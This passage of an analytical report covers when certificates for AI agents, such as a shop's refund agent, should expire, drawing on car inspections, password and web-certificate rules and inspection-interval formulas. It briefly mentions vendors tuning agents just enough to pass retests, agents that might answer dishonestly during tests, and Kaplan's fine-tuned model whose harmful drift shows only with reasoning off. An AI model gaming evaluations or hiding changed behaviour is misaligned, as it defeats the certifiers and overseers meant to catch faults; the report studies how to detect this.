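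Costs rose by $167 less per patient per year among the doctors who had to renew, about 2.5% of the average cost. That could be a benefit if these doctors ordered fewer unnecessary tests, but we can't tell from costs alone whether a test was necessary.

The second study, *Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification* (Hayes, Jackson and colleagues, 2014), compared internists whose certification expired with those whose certification did not, using a sample of 105 at four hospitals for US military veterans. It found no significant difference between the two groups on any of ten measures of good care, such as controlling blood pressure and screening for bowel cancer.

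This study is weaker evidence. Only 34 of the doctors had unlimited certificates, so some of the results are very imprecise. For example, the odds that doctors with expiring certificates gave aspirin after a heart attack could plausibly have been anywhere from 42% lower to 68% higher than for doctors with unlimited ones. Every doctor with an unlimited certificate had qualified earlier than every doctor in the other group. Hayes and colleagues adjusted for this, but because the groups didn't overlap, it is hard to separate the effect of the expiry date from the effect of experience.

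A later study, *Associations Between American Board of Internal Medicine Maintenance of Certification Status*, compared 1,260 internists who had or hadn't renewed, twenty years after they first qualified in 1991. ABIM, which runs the renewal programme, promotes research of this kind as evidence that renewal matters. But doctors who let a certificate lapse may be less interested in keeping up, or close to retirement, so their patients might have received different care whatever the renewal rules were. Renewal could still be a useful signal to patients, even if it didn't improve any doctor's work. A buyer could similarly learn something from a vendor's decision to renew its agent's certification, because a vendor that expects the agent to fail has less reason to pay for the test.

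A doctor resembles the refund agent only loosely. The internist who renewed in 2001 was the same person who had passed in 1991, with ten more years of practice. The refund agent may be running on a model that didn't exist when testers examined the agent, which is more like a new doctor practising under the old doctor's certificate. The two studies offer little evidence about whether an agent needs retesting after a change of model. They are more relevant to an agent that stays the same, and they suggest that a renewal requirement alone may have little benefit in that case.

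### Cars that miss their inspection

There is little evidence that regular car inspections prevent crashes, even though cars wear out and the case for inspecting them ought to be stronger than it is for software. In *Effect of Periodic Vehicle Inspection on Road Crashes and Injuries*, Martín-delosReyes, Lardelli-Claret and colleagues (2021) screened 5,065 references and found only six studies that followed individual vehicles or drivers and met their standards.

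One of the six was a true experiment. In Norway in the late 1980s, Fosser randomly assigned 46,000 cars to yearly inspections for three years, 46,000 to a single inspection and 112,000 to none. The groups' accident rates did not differ significantly. However, Norwegian inspectors were also stopping up to 20% of vehicles a year for random roadside checks. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding scheduled inspections to random ones, and the result might differ in a country without roadside checks.

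Christensen and Elvik returned to the question in 2007 with records of 253,098 Norwegian cars. Inspections greatly reduced the number of defects, and cars with defects crashed more often, yet accident rates did not fall after inspections. The researchers suggested that drivers may take more risks in a car they believe to be safe. Another possibility is that careless owners both neglect their brakes and drive badly, so they keep crashing after a garage has fixed the brakes. Certifiers of agents could also reduce faults without reducing harm if they chose to check for faults that are easy to find and repair. For example, tidying the refund agent's instructions will improve its inspection report, but it will save money only if the untidy instructions were causing bad refunds.

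New Jersey ended its car safety inspections in August 2010. In *It's No Accident* (2018), Hoagland and Woolley estimated what would have happened if inspections had continued. They built a "synthetic New Jersey", a mix of states that kept inspections, weighted to match New Jersey's record before the change. One version was 41% Massachusetts, 32% Virginia and 26% Rhode Island, with a trace of Louisiana. In the five years after the repeal, deaths in crashes involving car failure did not rise significantly in the real state compared with the synthetic one. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if each of the other states had ended inspections instead, they found differences at least as large, so New Jersey's could easily be chance.

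This is good evidence against a large rise in deaths. A small rise would be hard to see in one state, partly because few fatal crashes involve a recorded defect. Police at the scene often can't tell whether a car had a defect, according to earlier work cited by Martín-delosReyes and colleagues.

The main study that did find a benefit from inspections covers the whole United States. In *The Impact of Periodic Passenger Vehicle Safety Inspection Programs on Roadway Fatalities*, Acharya, AitBihiOuali and colleagues (2023) estimated that states with inspections had 5.5% fewer road deaths per registered car between 1980 and 2015, with a plausible range of 0.4% to 10.6%. CITA, an international association for vehicle inspection, partly supported the research, according to its *The benefits of safety inspection in the US* (2023).

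The 5.5% figure looks high. Two US studies found that defects wholly or partly explain about 3% of fatal crashes, so even an inspection that caught every defect would prevent no more than that. Other studies attribute up to 19% of crashes to defects, which would make 5.5% possible. A benefit near the bottom of the range would fit most of the evidence, including the null results from Norway and New Jersey.

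### How fast an inspection wears off

The vehicle research also includes a direct measurement of decay, which AI certification lacks. If inspections make cars safer and the effect fades, cars should crash least just after an inspection and more often as the next one approaches. A study of New Zealand cars in the early 1980s found this pattern.

Olesen, Øhlenschlæger and colleagues (2023), in *Effekten af periodisk syn på ulykkesrisikoen*, studied whether crash risk depends on the time since a car's last inspection. They used data from Denmark, where owners must have their cars inspected every two years once the cars are four years old. They matched each of 72,089 cars that crashed between 2009 and 2017 with five similar cars. Overall, they found no such link. The risk was 3% higher three to six months after an inspection than just after one, but this difference was only marginally significant.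 Cars over ten years old showed no special effect either.

Cars became much more reliable between the two studies, which may explain the difference. An interval that made sense for one generation of cars may be too short for a later one, and the same could happen with agents.

The Danish result is a reason not to inspect more often, and Danish owners already pay about €85 million a year for 1.28 million inspections, or €67 each. But it doesn't show that the date is useless. The study included only cars that had kept to the schedule, and their owners may have looked after them because another inspection was coming. About a third of the crashed vehicles also had no recorded registration number, which could have hidden part of the effect.

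More frequent car inspections may have reduced crashes in New Zealand. Cars inspected every six months crashed 8% less often (range 0.4% to 15%) than expected from the crash rate of cars inspected yearly. But Olesen and colleagues report that the extra inspections cost owners more than the prevented crashes saved.

The results are more favourable for lorries and other heavy vehicles. *Effects on accidents of technical inspections of heavy goods vehicles in Norway* (Elvik, 2022) found that 20% more inspections were associated with 4% to 6% fewer accidents, and 20% fewer inspections with 5% to 8% more. The study compares totals over time, so other factors may have contributed. Still, inspections plausibly do more for vehicles that carry heavy loads over long distances. By the same reasoning, an AI agent that makes payments all day should be checked more often than one that recommends shoes.

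In May 2026 a European Parliament committee rejected yearly tests for cars over ten years old, partly because it saw too little evidence that they would reduce accidents, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back cross-border roadworthiness car certificates*. A provisional deal in December keeps the two-year interval. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter controls on odometer fraud and modern car systems inspections* reports that the deal would also let authorities order a check after a major accident, and would add tests for newer equipment such as automatic emergency braking.

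New Hampshire has dropped the expiry date for vehicle inspections. Police there stopped enforcing expired inspection stickers early in 2026, according to New Hampshire Bulletin's *NH Republicans celebrate end of vehicle inspections as EPA head visits* (2026). Drivers can still be fined for bald tyres or a cracked windscreen, according to NHPR's *EPA takes initial steps to approve end of NH vehicle inspection program* (2026). It is too early to know how the change has affected crashes.

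These results look too pessimistic for AI in one respect. A car inspection doesn't test the driver, and driving causes most crashes, but a certifier can test the model that makes the refund agent's decisions. On the other hand, a careful car owner can see tyres wearing down and replace them between inspections, while an agent may change completely overnight when its provider updates the model.

### Why passwords no longer expire

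Many employers used to make staff change their passwords every few months to lock out anyone who had secretly copied an old one. NIST, whose guidelines many organisations follow, once recommended regular resets but later dropped that advice, according to ISACA's *NIST's New Password Rule Book*.

NIST explains that people choose weaker passwords when they know they will soon have to replace them. When the time comes, they often make a small change to the old password, such as increasing a number. A thief who knows the old password was "Lisbon7" can then guess "Lisbon8".

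In 2010, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter measured how easily a thief who knew an old password could guess the next one. They used the password histories of more than 7,700 former accounts at the University of North Carolina, which made users change their passwords every three months. Their program tried the most likely changes to an old password. For 17% of accounts, it found the next password in fewer than five guesses, few enough to type into a login page. If a thief had also stolen the university's file of scrambled passwords, and so could guess without limit, the program would have found 41% of the new passwords within about three seconds each.

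These figures also mean that a thief with a handful of guesses would usually have failed, so expiry did some good. But it encouraged everyone to use weaker passwords all the time, which helped thieves who had never seen a user's old password.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) forbids routine password expiry. Under the volume known as SP 800-63B, services "SHALL NOT require subscribers to change passwords periodically", but they must force a change if there is evidence that someone has compromised the password. The previous version only advised against routine changes.

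This kind of trigger works only if someone notices the theft, and NIST doesn't rely on it alone. Services must reject new passwords that appear on a list of common or leaked ones, and they must limit failed guesses. A password that is the only protection for an account must have at least 15 characters. These measures make passwords harder to steal or guess, which reduces the need for an expiry date.

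A password that nobody has stolen or guessed is as good after five years as it was on the first day. The same is true of the line of code that enforces the €200 limit, but not of most of the refund agent, such as the model's judgement about which orders are genuine. Renewing the agent's certification is more like changing a password, because a vendor that knows roughly what the certifier will test can adjust the agent just enough to pass, much as the user in Lisbon adds one to a number.

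### Why web certificates will last only 47 days

Browsers check web certificates to confirm that they have reached the right site. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and certificate issuers agree on common rules, voted to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 47. The limit fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029.

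One reason is that revocation is unreliable. If a thief copies a site's secret key, the issuer can revoke the certificate, but many browsers don't check the status of every certificate. Those that do often accept the certificate if they get no reply, because otherwise a fault at the issuer could make thousands of sites unreachable. A thief who controls the connection can therefore block the reply. The expiry date is much harder to evade because it is part of the certificate, and the browser compares it with the clock.

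A thief who steals a website certificate's private key can use the certificate until it expires if browsers don't detect that it has been revoked. If the theft is equally likely at any point in the certificate's life, the thief has an average of 199 days with a 398-day certificate and about 24 days with a 47-day one.

Such short lives are practical because software can handle the renewal. It proves to the issuer that the site's owner still controls the domain name, then collects and installs the new certificate, often for free and without human involvement. Renewing by hand will become much harder. A company with 500 certificates whose staff miss one renewal in every hundred would have about five outages a year with 398-day certificates and about 39 with 47-day ones.

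A missed renewal can interrupt a working service. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's network software left millions of customers of the British mobile network O2 without data for most of a day. Nobody had attacked the network, and the equipment was otherwise working. If the refund agent stopped automatically when its certificate expired, a forgotten renewal would leave the shop's customers waiting for an employee, even if nothing was wrong with the agent.

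Parts of the refund agent closely resemble a web certificate. A program can confirm every day, at almost no cost, that the agent still runs the certified model version, that the control code is unchanged and that every refund matches an order. That proof could expire within weeks or even days. Testing whether the agent can resist a new fraud costs much more. At the €30,000 assumed earlier for a full revalidation, renewing every 47 days would cost the shop more than €230,000 a year.

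### When a short expiry date pays off

Web certificates expire sooner than car inspections largely because they are easier to renew. A website can renew eight times a year for almost no money, while a Danish driver pays €67 and loses part of a morning. For an agent, the effort depends on which part of the claim the certifier checks. A single expiry date for the whole certificate would put every check on the same schedule, so the certifier would run the easy checks too rarely or the demanding ones too often.

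Renewal must also test what people want to be sure of. A web certificate certifies only that the holder controls a certain domain name, and renewal tests that. A password reset tested only whether the new password differed from the old one, not whether a thief could guess it. Car inspections fall in between, because they reliably find worn brakes but can't identify a reckless driver. Renewal could work better for the refund agent than for the car if the testers try to cheat the agent in new ways. If they only read its policy documents, renewal would resemble the password reset.

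A third condition is how well withdrawal works. An expiry date matters less where the issuer can learn of a problem quickly and everyone sees that the certificate has been withdrawn. This is why the EU's plan to drop the five-year limit on medical-device certificates depends on reviewers being able to see incident reports. Withdrawal currently works poorly for agents, because wrong refunds may go unnoticed and suspending a certificate achieves little if the shop leaves the badge on its website.

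Short expiry dates solve this problem on the web only because browsers enforce them, by warning the visitor or refusing to open the page. Elsewhere, people can ignore an expiry date as easily as a withdrawal. Rigsrevisionen, Denmark's national audit office, reports that about 15,000 vehicles were regularly going without their compulsory inspection before the law changed in 2012. The government expected the change to reduce that number to between 2,000 and 3,000. The refund agent's customers never see its certificate, and nothing like a browser checks it for them. The date would have more effect if the shop's payment company or insurer checked it automatically and lowered the refund limit once the certificate expired.

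## How can a revalidation schedule be set, and what should happen when a certificate lapses?

A payment company could lower the refund agent's limit on the day its certificate expires, but someone has to set the expiry date. Testing the agent too often will cost a shop more than fraud would have, while testing too rarely may let the same fault lose money for months. Engineers have long had this problem with equipment that can fail unnoticed, such as standby generators, and their standard formula is a good starting point.

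### The cheapest interval

Suppose a full revalidation costs c and the shop does one every T months, so testing costs c/T a month. As in the earlier model of decay, unnoticed changes make the certified claim false at a rate of λ per month. While the claim is false, the expected harm is H a month. If a fault is equally likely to start at any time between two tests, it lasts T/2 months on average before a test finds it, so faults cost about HλT/2 a month. The total monthly cost is roughly

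c/T + HλT/2

A longer interval makes testing cheaper and faults more expensive. The total is lowest when the two costs are equal, which happens at

T = √(2c/(Hλ))

*Inspection Policies*, a textbook chapter on maintenance, derives this interval and notes that it has the same form as a classic formula for how much stock to order at a time.

In the shop's budget, c is €30,000. If H is €50,000, the cost of 250 false refunds at the €200 limit, the best interval is 3.5 months when λ is 0.1 and 7.7 months when good triggers cut λ to 0.02.

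| | No triggers (λ = 0.1) | Good triggers (λ = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Best interval | 3.5 months | 7.7 months |
| Cost of scheduled tests | €8,700 a month | €3,900 a month |
| Expected harm from faults | €8,700 a month | €3,900 a month |

In this example, the triggers also add the cost of about one extra retest a year. Even if that retest were another full revalidation, at about €2,400 a month, the shop would still pay much less than it would without triggers.

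All these totals exceed the €5,000 a month that the agent saves a small shop. With H at €50,000, the shop would do better to answer complaints itself or reduce H. One cheap way to reduce H is to cap total refunds in the control code. If the cap lowered H to €10,000 and the triggers worked, the best interval would be about 17 months, and scheduled tests and faults together would cost about €3,500 a month.

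λ is the least certain of these numbers, but the formula is forgiving. If the true λ is four times the shop's estimate, the shop will test half as often as it should, and its total cost will be only about 25% above the minimum.

The shop can also run different checks at different intervals. Suppose a €2,000 automated test can find 60% of faults and only a full revalidation finds the rest. Applying the formula to each test separately gives an automated test every five weeks and a full revalidation every five and a half months. If the shop uses no triggers, this schedule cuts the total cost from €17,300 to €14,400 a month.

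A full revalidation every 3.5 months may be impossible. If each one took ten weeks, the upper end of Fin's estimate for AIUC-1, the agent would be under assessment two-thirds of the time.

### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that a test finds every fault, takes no time and leads to an immediate repair. If each test finds only half of the faults, a fault lasts 1.5T months on average instead of 0.5T, and the best interval falls from 3.5 months to 2. This shorter interval still assumes that a later test may find a fault that an earlier one missed. If the test cannot detect a certain kind of fraud, running it more often adds cost without finding that fraud.

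Repairs take time as well. *When to Retrain* (2026), a study of models that make predictions on a stream of new data, points out that the old model keeps running until its replacement is ready. If the shop took a month to repair each fault, the extra harm would be λH, or €5,000 a month with λ at 0.1. This harm doesn't depend on T, so testing more often wouldn't reduce it. The shop would have to repair faults faster or switch off the refund tool during repairs.

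The formula is also accurate only when λT is small. The exact calculation in *Inspection Policies* gives 3.9 and 8.2 months for the refund agent, so the error hardly matters in that case. It can be much larger when tests are expensive. In *Further Approximate Optimum Inspection Intervals*, Leung (2005) describes a machine that earns $1,000 a day until it fails, on average after 100 days. Each inspection costs $90,000 and a replacement costs $5,000. The best interval is about 467 days, which earns the owner about $9 a day. The square-root formula gives 138 days, at which the owner would lose about $138 a day.

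The same thing can happen to the shop. With H at €1,500, the cost of the fraudsters' trick in the earlier example, and λ at 0.1, the formula gives an interval of 20 months. But a full revalidation would never pay for itself, because the test costs €30,000 and a repair saves only €15,000 on average (€1,500 a month for the average of ten months before the next fault). The shop would need a cheaper test, or a reason other than its own losses to pay for this one.

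Retraining has a similar gap between theory and practice. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) explains that the best schedule depends on the cost of retraining, the cost of mistakes and the model's future performance. It adds that businesses commonly retrain at fixed intervals instead, partly because there is little evidence about when smarter schedules do better.

### Rare disasters

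Suppose a fault could also let someone copy the whole customer database, causing €20 million of harm. If the chance of this is 1 in 10,000 per month of invalid operation, it adds €2,000 to H and the best interval barely changes. If the chance is 1 in 100, it adds €200,000 and the interval falls from 3.5 months to about 1.5. The shop has no good way to tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

An average is also a poor guide for a shop that would go bankrupt if the disaster happened once. The thief might need only an hour, so a test the following month would come too late. Testing can't rule out such rare events either. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a model causing harm once in 100,000 attempts would have a 37% chance of passing all of 100,000 tests. The shop should deal with this risk through the agent's design, for example by giving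 it a look-up tool that can return only one customer's order at a time.

*Inspection Policies* describes another way to set the interval, without estimating H. The owner of a standby generator chooses the highest acceptable chance that the generator is broken when the power fails, then finds the longest inspection interval that keeps the chance within that limit. If the shop's insurer wanted the certificate to be invalid no more than 5% of the time, the shop would have to test every month if λ is 0.1, or every five months if λ is 0.02. Someone still has to justify the 5%, but an insurer may find that easier than putting a price on a disaster.

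### How many test cases a retest needs

A retest can check whether the agent's failure rate is low enough, or whether it has risen since the last test. Detecting a rise takes many more test cases.

As in the change plan described earlier, an agent that fails 1% of the time has only a 5% chance of passing all 300 tasks. In general, if an agent passes all of n independent tasks, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence. Passing all 300 tasks therefore supports a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug companies use the same "rule of 3" when a trial finds no cases of a side effect.

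The certifier needs about 1,140 tasks in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 4%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting a doubling at lower failure rates requires more tasks. Kaur calculates that distinguishing a 1% failure rate from 0.5% takes 4,670 tasks per model.

Small quarterly tests will usually miss a decline of this size. With 100 tasks a quarter, the agent would fail two on average before the decline and four after it, and about 25% of the time the later result would be no worse than the earlier one. With 300 tasks, the chance of detecting the decline is only about 30%. The certifier could combine four quarters of results and compare the total with the previous year's, but the shop would have to wait a year for the answer.

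The certifier can use fewer tasks by giving both versions the same ones, so that neither gets an easier set by chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a sample-size formula for such comparisons. Suppose that, out of all the tasks, the new version fails 2.5% that the old one passed and passes 0.5% that the old one failed. The certifier could then detect a doubling of the failure rate, from 2% to 4%, with about 590 tasks instead of 1,140.

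These numbers assume that the tasks are independent. If 300 staged frauds are ten variations on each of 30 stories, an agent that falls for one variation will probably fall for others. If outcomes for the same story have a modest correlation of 0.1, the 300 frauds count as about 158 independent tasks under Kaur's correction, which supports a claim of "below 1.9%". Kaur also warns against counting each message from a human tester as a separate trial. A tester who tries a hundred approaches, each based on the agent's last reply, has run one trial.

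One such trial can still provide strong evidence. Suppose a tester can defraud 90% of weak agents but only 10% of sound ones. If the tester fails, the odds that the agent is weak fall by a factor of nine. If the tester could defraud 85% of sound agents instead of 10%, even five failures in a row would cut the odds by less than a factor of eight. Kaur recommends measuring testers' success against a system with a known weakness, which few laboratories report doing. For the shop, the certifier could build a copy of the agent that doesn't look up orders and measure how often testers defraud it.

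When no program can check the answers, certifiers may use another AI model as a judge, and the judge's mistakes affect the result. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) adjust for this by first comparing the judge with people on a small set of answers. Suppose the judge catches 90% of real failures but also flags 2% of good answers. It will flag about 2.9% of the answers from an agent that fails 1% of the time, and 2% of those from a perfect agent. If people have checked the judge on only 500 good answers and 50 bad ones, the method allows for uncertainty about the judge by passing an agent only if the judge flags less than about 1.8% of its 10,000 answers. A perfect agent would then fail more often than it passed. Having people check more answers would help more here than running more tests.

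### What to run again and what to replace

Mirto and colleagues found that nobody has yet worked out how to refresh the evidence on an agent when its memory, tools or workflows change. The table shows one way to divide the 1,500 automated conversations in the shop's budget. Human testing would run alongside these conversations.

| Part of the retest | Conversations | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | 600 | Compare the agent with the version last certified |
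| New hidden frauds | 300 | Support a claim of fewer than 1% failures |
| Recent real complaints | 300 | Cover what customers ask for now |
| Tests aimed at changes | 300 | Look for faults that a new model, tool or rule could cause |

The fixed set is useful only if the certifier keeps everything else the same, including the fake order records and the wording of each complaint. Because tests go out of date, the certifier also needs frauds that the shop has never seen. Hsu and colleagues propose a hidden set of scenarios that changes over time, though they intend it mainly for comparing agents at different banks.

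The shop needs real complaints because test writers tend to write similar things. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real questions to chatbots, and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. The real questions came from ordinary users, so the test sets may still resemble real attacks. The shop needs both honest and fraudulent complaints, because its agent can fail by refusing an honest customer or by paying a fraudster.

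For the tests aimed at changes, Hsu and colleagues list easily forgotten situations, such as a tool that stops responding, out-of-date records, conflicting instructions and an employee who is slow to take over. If the shop has connected a new order system, the certifier might make that system time out halfway through a refund and check whether the agent issues the refund twice.

The certifier must also test the agent with the settings the shop uses. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned a small open model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, then asked it unrelated questions about its own interests. When three-quarters of the advice was harmful and the model could reason before answering, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on good advice. When Kaplan switched reasoning off, the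 same model gave acceptable answers 30 percentage points less often than the one trained on good advice. Kaplan caused this change deliberately, and larger models may behave differently. But businesses turn reasoning down to save money, so a shop that plans to should pay for tests at both settings.

Certifiers could copy a simple precaution from Kaplan's method. Before comparing two versions, he tested each one twice to measure how much its score changed by chance. The two scores typically differed by about 3 points. Using 30 questions, each asked in six different ways, he could reliably detect changes of about 3 to 11 points, depending on the model. Detecting changes half that size would take four times as many questions. In an early run, some kinds of behaviour got worse while the overall score stayed the same, so the refund agent's certifier should report results for late parcels, damaged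 goods and fraud separately.

### A renewal with two limits

*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) sets out one of the few recertification procedures for agents precise enough to follow step by step. The procedure certifies words, to make sure that two agents mean the same thing by them. For example, the refund agent might ask a warehouse agent whether an item is "damaged". If the warehouse agent counts a torn box as damage and the refund agent doesn't, the shop could lose money.

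To certify the word, the tester shows both agents the same returned items. Each agent answers that the word applies, that it doesn't, or that it can't say, and the tester records the answers in a public ledger. The tester then calculates an upper limit on how often the agents contradict each other, allowing for the sample size, and coverage, which is how often both agents gave a definite answer when at least one did. The word passes if the limit is low enough and coverage is high enough.

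At each renewal, the tester draws a fresh sample from recent events and recalculates both numbers. If either is on the wrong side of its limit, the word loses its certificate, and the agents may no longer use it for decisions they need to agree on. Without the coverage rule, two agents could avoid contradictions by rarely giving a definite answer.

Suppose the maximum allowed contradiction rate is 5%, and the agents contradict each other on 4 of 200 items. The upper limit is 4.4%, so "damaged" passes. At renewal they contradict each other on 6 of 200, the upper limit is 5.7%, and the word fails. This could easily be chance. If the true contradiction rate stayed at 2%, the word would still fail about 37% of renewals with samples of 200, but almost none with samples of 1,000.

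Schoenegger and colleagues tested renewal only in a simulation, with agents that used six colour words. When one agent's use of a word changed, contradictions on the certified words rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. Recertification removed the word and brought the rate back to about 2%, but left the agents with an average of 3.5 certified words instead of 4.4. A separate step, in which one agent adopted the other's meaning and both retook the test, raised the average to 4.0.

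The procedure has two large gaps. Schoenegger and colleagues recommend more frequent renewals where agents change quickly, but don't say how frequent. They also assume that agents answer honestly during the test, though they suggest random timing and hidden test items in case future agents don't.

The two limits would suit the refund agent. The certifier could require that fewer than 1% of staged frauds succeed and that the agent settle at least 70% of honest complaints itself. An agent that passed every complaint to an employee would never pay a fraudster, but it would fail the renewal because it would settle no honest complaints itself.

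### What to do when the certificate lapses

When the refund agent's certificate lapses, the shop can stop the agent, lower its refund limit, have an employee approve every refund, or let the agent keep running for a grace period. The table estimates what each choice would cost for one month. It assumes that H is €50,000, that the last test was 3.5 months ago and that λ is 0.1, which gives roughly a one-in-three chance that the claim is false during the month. It also assumes that the agent makes 500 refunds a month, half of them over €50, that fraudsters don't make more attempts when the limit is lower, and that employees catch nine in ten false refunds.

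| Response | Extra staff time | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Grace period with no changes | €0 | €16,000 |
| Refund limit cut to €50 | €1,250 | €4,000 |
| Employee approves every refund | €500 | €1,600 |
| Agent stopped | €5,000 | €0 |

Human approval is the cheapest choice here because a quick look at the order record prevents most of the harm. It would be much less useful if the agent's mistakes were hard to see or the employees approved everything without looking. If H were only €1,500, a month's grace would cost about €500 and be a reasonable choice.

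In Baxi's scheme, permissions shrink as a certificate ages, but an agent that needs a permission above its current tier can take the tests for that tier straight away. If it passes, it gets the permission and a new certification date, and if it fails, it gets a list of the scores that were too low. This is more flexible than a fixed renewal date, but Baxi doesn't explain what happens to contracts that an agent accepted before it lost the right to make them. The shop would have a similar problem if its agent had promised a customer €150 and the limit fell to €50 an hour later. The simplest rule would be for an employee to take over every open conversation and honour any promise that matches a real order.

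Employees can take over only if they are ready. Hsu and colleagues would test this by measuring how long a person takes to notice a request for help, how long they need to get proper control, and what the agent does in the meantime. The shop could rehearse a lapse for one afternoon a year to find out before the expiry date whether employees still remember how to issue refunds by hand.

Something other than the agent must enforce the new limits. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes a check in the underlying infrastructure that an application's code can't bypass. For the shop, the payment tool could read the certificate's status before each refund and require an employee's approval if the certificate is no longer valid. A forgotten renewal would then slow refunds without stopping the service.

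The response should also depend on why the certificate lapsed. If the agent failed a test, the shop should switch off the affected tool until it has repaired the fault. If the shop changed the model and the new version hasn't passed yet, returning to the old one may be enough. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) treats retraining a model, alerting staff and returning to an earlier version as separate choices with separate costs, whereas earlier researchers mostly considered only whether to retrain. If the certificate simply reached its expiry date, the agent is probably as good as it was the day before, and human approval should be enough.

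A failed retest also raises doubts about past decisions. At 1,000 complaints a month, the refund agent would have handled about 3,500 since its last successful test. A program can compare all the refunds with the order records. Wrong refusals are harder to find, so an employee should read a sample of the refusals and reopen similar cases if many are wrong.

### When people depend on the agent

Stopping an agent can do more harm than leaving it on. If S is the harm from stopping it for a month and H is the harm from running it for a month while the claim is false, stopping is better only if the chance that the claim is false is greater than S/H. For the refund agent, S is about €5,000 and H is €50,000, so if the shop could only stop the agent or leave it running, it should stop it once that chance exceeds about 10%.

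Suppose instead that a city uses an agent to make emergency payments to people who can't afford food. The city estimates that stopping the agent for a month would do €400,000 of harm, while a month of fraud would cost €50,000. On those figures, the city should keep the agent running even if it is certain that the claim is false, and add whatever checks it can. The answer could be different if the fault made the agent refuse people who qualified, because both choices would then leave people without food.

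Such figures include an unstated judgement about who suffers. A wrong payment costs the city money it can probably spare, while a missed payment can leave a family hungry. An organisation running such a service should decide before the certificate lapses who may keep an uncertified agent running, and for how long. Hsu and colleagues allow three responses when no valid claim covers an agent: fix the problem, suspend the agent's work, or formally accept the high risk in writing. Written acceptance seems right for the city, provided a named official signs it and it expires within weeks.

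The certifier can reduce the problem by refusing to certify an essential service that has no fallback. The city might need enough trained staff to make the most urgent payments by hand, even if that cancels some of the savings from using an agent.

### Telling people

A public register lets people check a certificate without relying on the badge on the shop's website. Each entry should give the agent's version, the scope, the date of the last test and the current status. It should distinguish an expired certificate from one the certifier withdrew after a failed test, since readers should react very differently to the two.

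The register could also publish the counts behind each result, such as 300 staged frauds and no wrong refunds. Schoenegger and colleagues record every answer in their public ledger so that outsiders can repeat the calculation. A fraud test can't be that open, because the shop could study the questions and fraudsters could copy the ones that worked, so the certifier could keep the conversations secret. It should announce a suspension immediately but describe the weakness only after the shop has repaired it, so that fraudsters can't exploit it.

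The shop's insurer and payment company may change their terms if the certificate lapses, so they need to know in advance. Notice 60 days before expiry would give them time to ask questions. Customers need to know that refunds may take longer and how to reach an employee, but they have little use for news about the certificate itself. The shop should also contact anyone the agent wrongly refused, without waiting for them to ask.

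### When no auditor is available

Certificates can also lapse because nobody is free to renew them. The certifier in the earlier example had 240 clients and could do 260 tests a year. Even if renewals were spread evenly, at 20 a month, it would have room for only 20 unplanned retests a year.

A certifier can spread renewals by giving new clients first certificates of different lengths, between six and twelve months, and charging less for the shorter ones. It can also let clients renew two months early, with the new certificate expiring a year after the old one would have. Otherwise, clients who renewed early would lose two months they had paid for, so they would have little reason to do it. The drawback is that up to 14 months could then pass between tests.

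If the auditor is still late, a short extension is fairer than a lapse, but it doesn't improve the old evidence. If an agent's certifier allowed the same six months that are allowed after an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lapses, a sound claim would have a 45% chance of becoming false in that time, assuming λ is 0.1 per month.

The shop should therefore have to qualify for an extension. It could do so by applying at least three months before the expiry date, having no serious incidents and passing a fresh automated test, which needs no auditor. During the extension, an employee would approve every refund, and the register would show the certificate as "extended, not retested". The extension might last 60 days, and the shop could take its existing evidence to another certifier if its own still had nobody available.

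The certifier should follow published rules when it grants extensions, rather than decide each case as it likes, because an extension lets it keep a client without doing an audit. It should send its first available auditor to the agents that could do the most harm, even if other clients have waited longer.
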